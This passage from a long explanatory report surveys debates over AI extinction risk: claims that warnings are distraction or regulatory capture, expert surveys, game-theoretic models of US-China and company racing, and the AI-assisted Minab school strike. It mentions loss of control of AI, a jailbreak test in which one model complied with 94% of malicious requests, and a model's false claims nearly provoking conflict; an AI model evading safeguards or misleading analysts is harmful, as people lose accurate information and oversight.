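Other critics say talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" discussing existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers, such as military systems that help to kill people. She thought existential risk was a more comfortable subject for Silicon Valley than data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance or uncontrolled hacking incidents.

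The distraction argument can hold even if the people warning about superintelligence are sincere. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world that ignored the engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets and instead paid bloggers to think about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones at people. The jets would still be at risk, however sincere the bloggers were. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a scholarly version of the case by comparing AI with the car industry that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised in the 1960s. On this view, AI safety should concern the real harms that now fall mostly on marginalised communities, and engineers should examine whole social systems as well as the models inside them.

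But people can worry about one danger without neglecting another. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that more than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. Many of the same people also saw a real chance of extinction. Even if talk of extinction does crowd out other subjects, that is a reason to divide attention differently, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. Greenwood's comparison works only if takeover by AI is about as far-fetched as takeover by dogs.

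The last version concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking it in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes and cars. He wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Miller replies that only rich companies could afford the tests, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork, and that restrictions on freely downloadable models would force their users to buy from companies like Anthropic. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

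This is the most serious accusation, because Anthropic would benefit even if nobody were fooled. Much would depend on the details of the law. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would not affect Miller's ten-person start-up, although it might still hurt a large company that gives its models away. Miller's case is weaker on export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei also supports. Miller says the controls led China to build its own chip industry into a fierce competitor, which makes them a poor way to shut out rivals.

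Critics who worry about distraction and those who worry about capture often want opposite things. Greenwood presents the slow, bureaucratic regulation of drones as sensible, while Miller fears the burden of regulation. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) likewise argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent.

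### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers all three versions. He argues that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first claim he relies on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. They were mostly academics with no company affiliation, so few would profit from frightening the public about Anthropic's products. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

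Alexander then names individuals. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, began warning about it the same year. Others gave up or risked money to speak freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. He wrote in his resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears when they talk to the press.

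The estimates that Grey and Segerie collected also show no obvious gap between company leaders and outsiders. They list 10–25% for Amodei, 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. However, people become known for such estimates partly because they are worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, put the chance below 0.01%. As Alexander points out, LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who play down the danger can have a financial interest too.

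Alexander's second claim has good documentary support. A 62-page record shows Amodei debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Amodei said on a podcast in 2017, while working at OpenAI, that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Both men voiced these fears before there was anything to sell, so they are unlikely to have been part of a marketing plan.

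One of Alexander's stories also supports the motive claim. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that might prevent a catastrophic race. He later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of an argument in which he had taken a side. If his account is accurate, a senior executive heard nearly the same argument about racing as the one above and saw it as a distraction from beating the competition.

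There are several reasons to think the plots would be foolish. A laboratory can advertise its models' power by having them prove theorems, without telling customers that the product might kill them. The warnings have not drawn attention away from the companies' other problems, since the Associated Press discussed hacking by their agents in the same report. The warnings also seem a poor way to win favourable regulation, since President Trump called the talk of danger a "HOAX", campaigners asked for a ban, and Public Citizen went to court. Companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a warning that alarms voters might still impress investors, but these reasons make a coordinated deception unlikely.

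### What the survey can support

The 2024 survey is the fourth in a series led by Katja Grace, who defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It includes many people outside the companies and outside the small group who work full-time on AI risk. But the results Alexander cites do not compare academics with company staff, so they do not show whether academics are "just as concerned."

Answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For the version closest to the one Alexander quotes, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with high estimates pulled up the mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)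 gives a more extreme example from the same series. Researchers' median forecasts differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about machines doing most human professions or about the full automation of labour.

As with the panel of 272 experts, the people who choose to answer may also be more worried than those who do not. When organisers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard a version of the extinction question, the mean answer was 50.5%. That audience was clearly not typical, and conference authors are a much better sample.

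The survey is now two years old. Alexander thinks concern has probably grown since, and a newer survey supports this. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers' answers about extinction are still estimates, and knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone good at predicting what whole societies will do with it. The extinction question also leaves out why companies build AI, so the answers cannot show how much of the danger comes from profit or rivalry.

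### Sincere people can still write rules that suit them

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, accepts that the leading alarmists are sincere and that their warnings are not just marketing hype, but he writes that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to share it. He says nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement with close ties to Silicon Valley. This limits Alexander's second argument, because Amodei's 2013 debate was with Yudkowsky, one of the movement's founders. The debate shows that Amodei's worry is old and sincere, but not that he reached it independently. The conference survey is more useful on that point because it asked many researchers outside the community.

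Karpf's main concern is who makes the rules. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators at every frontier laboratory, common rules for laboratories in democratic countries, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows the practices it wants for others, and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

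Karpf examines the evaluators most closely. Amodei wants them to work inside the companies with employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors governments place in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the law requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the company pays evaluators as much as its engineers, they depend on its money. He expects a relationship like the one between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose books it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

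These are good reasons to want evaluators with public funding and legal authority. They are weaker reasons to reject the evaluators altogether, because a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer. The race to the top and regulatory capture can look the same from outside, because in both a company adopts a safeguard and then wants its rivals to have to do the same. To tell them apart, outsiders would have to ask whether the safeguard reduces the danger, and whether the company would also accept a rule that made it lose its lead.

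Companies and investors who oppose regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the story that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign. David Sacks, who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to Trump. Dismissing Amodei because of his financial interest would mean dismissing many of his critics too, and would leave the evidence about AI unaddressed.

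The leaders' sincerity would also be a problem for the idea that self-interest will protect everyone. If they believe their own warnings, they already fear for their lives, and most of them are still building the technology. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, examines a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option. The more responsible companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin considers Alexander one of his heroes and finds the plan thoughtful in tone. But he thinks it amounts to much the same thing as the openly nationalistic argument that America must dominate AI, because in both cases people who trust themselves speed up to stay ahead of people they don't trust.

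## Military rivalry: the arguments for and against racing, and the record

Buterin criticised a plan for companies, but governments reason about one another in much the same way. Americans who want their country to race, usually against China, argue that a lead in AI could become a decisive military lead, that China will not stop, and that a world led by an authoritarian state would be worse than some added risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone can believe all of this and still agree that competition makes AI more dangerous.

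### The case for staying ahead

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's short version of the argument for racing: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the reasoning in a 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage and wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake.

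In May 2026 the frontier laboratory Anthropic made a more detailed case in *2028* (2026). The paper first argues that AI could make repression easier. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and those people might refuse. AI systems could do the work instead, on a far larger scale. Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance quickly, because a government whose model gains the ability to find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms could use it within weeks. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview can find such flaws and combine them into attacks. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a similar model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure.

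Anthropic thinks American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It says Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped these practices.

Aschenbrenner's argument relies on a final victory, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. This makes Anthropic's argument easier to defend but less urgent, since a country that falls behind in such a contest can still catch up.

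Anthropic concedes that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It therefore accepts that competitive motives can make AI development more dangerous, and proposes a wide lead as the remedy. It also has evidence that it matters who leads. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

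A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. In the paper, Anthropic presents the lead as time to set rules and norms, but does not say how much of it laboratories would give up for safety work. Anthropic would also gain commercially from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

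### Why racing could hurt even the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's. AGI is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, using numbers that only rank the outcomes. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

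Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think its dangers are worse than supporters admit. Racing leaves safety researchers less time and makes tests for dangerous abilities much less useful, because a country in a hurry may not stop when a model fails them. Solving alignment would prevent only some of the disasters. A perfectly obedient AGI could still help a tyrant, and the prospect of one could frighten a rival into attacking before it was complete.

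One example is the danger to nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country's ability to strike back after being hit. If AI helped an enemy find a country's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, that country might fear losing them all at once and keep them ready to fire at the first sign of trouble. It might do the same if it wrongly believed the enemy could find them.

They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A slightly better model might give no decisive advantage, and a large lead would be hard to keep. Laboratories cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a country facing domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion could produce a large lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage.

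The second change matters more to the argument than the first. Making a mutual race worse does not alter a country's best move, because 1 is still better than 0. Even after both changes, a country that could not influence its rival would never do worse by racing, and would do better if there were any chance that the rival would race too.

The case for restraint therefore depends on whether American restraint would make China more likely to hold back. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, so that racing gives the United States a payoff of 1. Holding back gives it 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races anyway. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of China racing anyway is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think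 no rival is certain to do so.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China carries the risks of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They are cautious about predicting war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and few would attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. That might change if leaders saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war. Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive attack less likely, but it could also lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

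Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner, who thought a healthy lead would let the United States pause for safety work when it mattered most. His plan depends on China staying peaceful while America pulls ahead, and on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

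### When a pause would pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that self-interest alone could lead states to stop developing superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. This loss can be greater than the value of winning, which was not possible in the race model that Bostrom produced with Armstrong and Shulman.

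If the winner chose safety level *s*, the outcome is safe with probability *s*. Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15% risk of catastrophe that they base on surveys of experts. The expected payoff of state *i* against state *j* is:

P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

Racing against a state that pauses also improves the chance of winning. How much it helps depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is low, small differences in speed nearly decide who wins.

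Take two equal rivals, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2. If one races and the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 68%. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | 0.219 |
| **Race** | 0.475 | 0.275 |

Each state should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so they need to trust each other. Whatever the other does, each state races if *C* is below about 0.76 and pauses if it is above about 2.2. A leader who believed the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" would put *C* below zero, because losing to the rival scores 0 and death would have to score more.

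The general conditions are as follows, where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*:

- If the rival pauses, pausing pays when *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing pays when *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds in the example fall to about 0.23 and 1.2. But they rise to about 1.6 and 8.9 if *σ* is 0.1, because speed then counts for more. Governments confident that they knew how to build superintelligence would therefore need to fear it much more before they stopped.

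The result changes when the contest is unequal. Suppose one state would win 73% of the time at equal speed, and *C* is again 1. The leader does best by pausing even if the other state races, while the weaker state does best by racing even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It is awkward for Anthropic's view that a large American lead offers the best prospects for engagement with China on safety, because in the model a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the weaker state less willing. Anthropic might reply that a leader can use trade and access to chips to change its rival's payoffs. The model does not include that option.

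The model's idea of a pause is also generous, because pausing carries no risk and a state that pauses can still win. Even if both states pause, one of them safely gets superintelligence. That describes slow and perfectly careful development better than a moratorium, under which nobody would get it. The model also covers a single decision, whereas real governments would watch each other for years and could change course.

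Leaders act on their estimate of *C*, and Roussel and colleagues think that estimate is rising. They cite public letters, polls, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence shows concern among researchers and voters rather than leaders, and the American government has since put more emphasis on winning. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and both of the papers against racing, so the three are not independent.

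### Would China race anyway, and could anyone check?

Both sides' arguments depend on how likely China is to race if the United States does not, and on whether each country could check that the other was holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues still find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race.

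Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to the Chinese military's purchases of commercial models. It also reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, which weakens one of the 2025 arguments. But the visible evidence fits either a plan to reach superintelligence first or an effort to avoid falling behind, and a secret programme would not show up in public speeches.

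In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles and hurried to build their own. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead. *A Race to Extinction*, published in Harvard International Review in about 2023, used this "missile gap" to warn that the mere perception of an AI race could lead countries to neglect safety. The comparison shows that a false belief can start a race, but it doesn't show that the belief about China is false.

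Checking compliance would be harder than it was with missiles, which inspectors could count. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Training a leading model still takes large data centres, so inspectors could begin with those. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to make them unnecessary eventually, which would make inspections less reliable over time. Few people have made concrete proposals for punishing a major power that cheats, beyond severe economic sanctions.

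Rivals can cooperate in some ways without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment research for the same reason. Sharing it would help if a rival raced anyway, though a method that makes AI obey its developers would also make it more useful to an army.

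### Using AI in war and racing to build it

Military rivalry could lead armed forces to misuse the AI they already have, which is the danger news reports mostly cover. It could also lead governments to push laboratories to build more capable AI faster, and the arguments about superintelligence are mostly about this danger.

An AI-assisted air strike on a badly chosen target can kill hundreds of people, but it is weak evidence about the risk of human extinction. People order the strike, ordinary missiles carry it out, and commanders can stop the campaign. The AI system may not have resisted anyone or pursued a goal of its own. An order to skip safety tests, or military funding for a larger training run than a laboratory would otherwise attempt, would be better evidence that governments are making an existential catastrophe more likely.

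Mistakes in war are still relevant because they show whether institutions keep their checks when speed seems valuable. This matters because loss of control requires people to give AI systems the opportunity. Such mistakes could also start a larger war. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that a human analyst relied on false claims from an AI model, and that the result nearly led to conflict. If the report is accurate, this incident is closer to an existential threat than most failures of AI in war, because it involved two nuclear powers. Outsiders would need to see the analysis and know who stopped it to judge how near the two countries came to conflict.

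### Maven and the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the largest test so far of AI in choosing targets. The American military used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets and weapons. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number reached 13,000 within a month.

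On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ, but most include at least 120 children among the dead.

Early reports blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said the site had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake, and that a simple internet search could have prevented it.

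Later reports described warnings that had no effect. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note went unseen because military computer systems did not share information. CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that these warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's own targeting software.

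EconoTimes says Bloomberg gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI, outdated images and staff cuts had contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

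These accounts could all be partly true. People may have left a wrong entry in a database, Maven may have presented it as a target, and reviewers with hundreds of other targets to approve may have let it through. In that case the error was human, and AI helped people act on it before anyone checked it again. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

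The role of Anthropic's Claude is also unclear. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Secrecy here also keeps the developer from learning from a failure, because its customer will not describe what happened.

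The Pentagon has released very little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March, Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to discuss the strike or whether AI had a role. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the review had been almost finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it until after the November elections. Newsweek reported that the review was still unreleased on November 26.

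Without that report, outsiders do not know what Maven displayed, how long anyone looked at it, or whether a slower campaign would have caught the mistake. They also do not know the error rate, since one terrible mistake among 13,000 targets could mean either that the system is unusually accurate or that there were other mistakes nobody has counted.

The war is also a small test of the idea that better AI brings decisive military power. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) concludes that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This is a reason to doubt that a modest lead in AI wins wars, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might do things that no targeting system can.

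### Who sets the limits on military use

The day before the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute over the military's use of the company's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in.

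This is the same trap described in the economic argument for the motive claim, except that here the companies are competing for a military contract. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon that week and said it included similar limits. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government later told a court it had used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran.

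The dispute is good evidence that a military customer can pressure a laboratory over its rules. It is weaker evidence that the military makes laboratories build more capable models sooner, since the two sides argued about models that already existed. Outsiders cannot see how the limits work in classified operations, and a company may not be able to either. A promise to keep people in charge of weapons means little if nobody outside the armed forces can find out what those people did.

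The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. The command is meant to begin work by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. This would make military use of AI more organised and probably more common. Drones need small, fast and cheap software, so the command may do little to speed up work on the largest models. Its effect will depend on how much the drones decide for themselves and whether the command pays laboratories to develop new abilities. Budgets may eventually reveal those payments, but armed forces seldom publish how much their drones decide for themselves.

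### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

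These meetings are some evidence against the claim that China will race no matter what, because a government set on racing would have less reason to discuss limits. But talking takes little effort, and a country that wanted its rival to slow down would talk too. Neither government has announced a limit on how capable its AI may become. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders agreed to anything that one of them could break.

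Progress on regulating weapons has been slow but more public. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether to make them binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

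Such rules could prevent some deaths and slow the automation of war, but they would cover weapons, not the research that makes general AI systems more capable. They would also be hard to enforce, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on software that armies do not show their rivals.

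## What models and experiments show about competition and safety

Rivals who fear a catastrophe might cut safety work to stay ahead, or they might slow down because a catastrophe would ruin them too. Researchers cannot tell which from the real race, because there is only one and it has not finished. Economists and game theorists have therefore built simplified races with exact rules, and researchers have had people and language models play one of them.

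The models disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a competitor achieves by slowing down. Slowing down may make a catastrophe much less likely, or it may only let someone else win.

### How a narrow lead produces cut corners

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

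Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going just below *s* − *d*. The follower compares two payoffs:

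- If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it undercuts the leader, it expects almost *s* − *d*.

Undercutting is worthwhile when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* without making undercutting worthwhile. A lower level would add danger without any benefit, so the leader chooses exactly *d*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

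When one team leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether or not it undercuts the leader, so it has no reason to do so. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the added risk comes entirely from the teams' enmity, which illustrates the claim about motives. The risk is highest when the teams are equally capable, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, until neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

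The danger also depends on how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, the best team is usually far enough ahead to be careful and still win. With enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1, their formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The risk is higher with five teams because the best two tend to be closer in capability. With *μ* = 4, the figures fall to 23% and 45%.

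These percentages are so high partly because, in the model, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and they are not estimates of the real danger. Suppose instead that such a team had only a 10% chance of causing one. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower would now be willing to drop every precaution to win, and the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.2, half of what it chose before. The total chance of disaster would be 8%. Even in this pessimistic model, then, teams take somewhat more care when the technology is more dangerous.

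With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader expects a payoff of 0.2 and the follower expects nothing. Both teams would also do better if they tossed a coin and the winner built the AI with complete safety, since each would then expect 0.5. In the unpublished *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that laboratories are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they have such alternatives, including choosing at random who drops out and agreeing to publish safety research. But whoever lost the toss would be tempted to keep racing, so Ord's argument depends on how well the agreement can be enforced.

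### Why more competitors can mean more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause doom but delays it. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

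A simplified example shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the money spent on speed. A lone firm is certain to be first, so spending more on speed can't improve its chance. If one of two equal firms spends 10% more on speed, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, an improvement of about 5%. With ten equal firms, the same 10% raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, an improvement of about 9%. A small firm's rivals hold more of the total chance of being first, so it has more to win from them and gains more from each dollar it moves from safety to speed.

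The firm also cannot protect itself by dropping out, since a rival could still cause the catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

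This helps to explain why some company leaders say publicly that they fear the technology they are building. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds everyone frees each of them from the pressure to keep up. A call for regulation could then be both sincere and self-interested, which people tend to overlook when they argue about whether such warnings are self-serving.

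In the model, giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, each expects to gain from AGI and has something to protect, so it may use extra computing power to improve safety as well as speed. Limiting access to computing power could then backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is close to what critics of regulatory capture fear. A public project that puts safety first also helps in the model, because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. This gives some support to the unhurried public project that separates the claim about motives from the claim about technology, although the private race would continue alongside it.

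These results assume that being first is enormously valuable, which is the weakest premise in the economic argument for the motive claim. If several firms could share the market profitably, each would have less reason to shift money away from safety.

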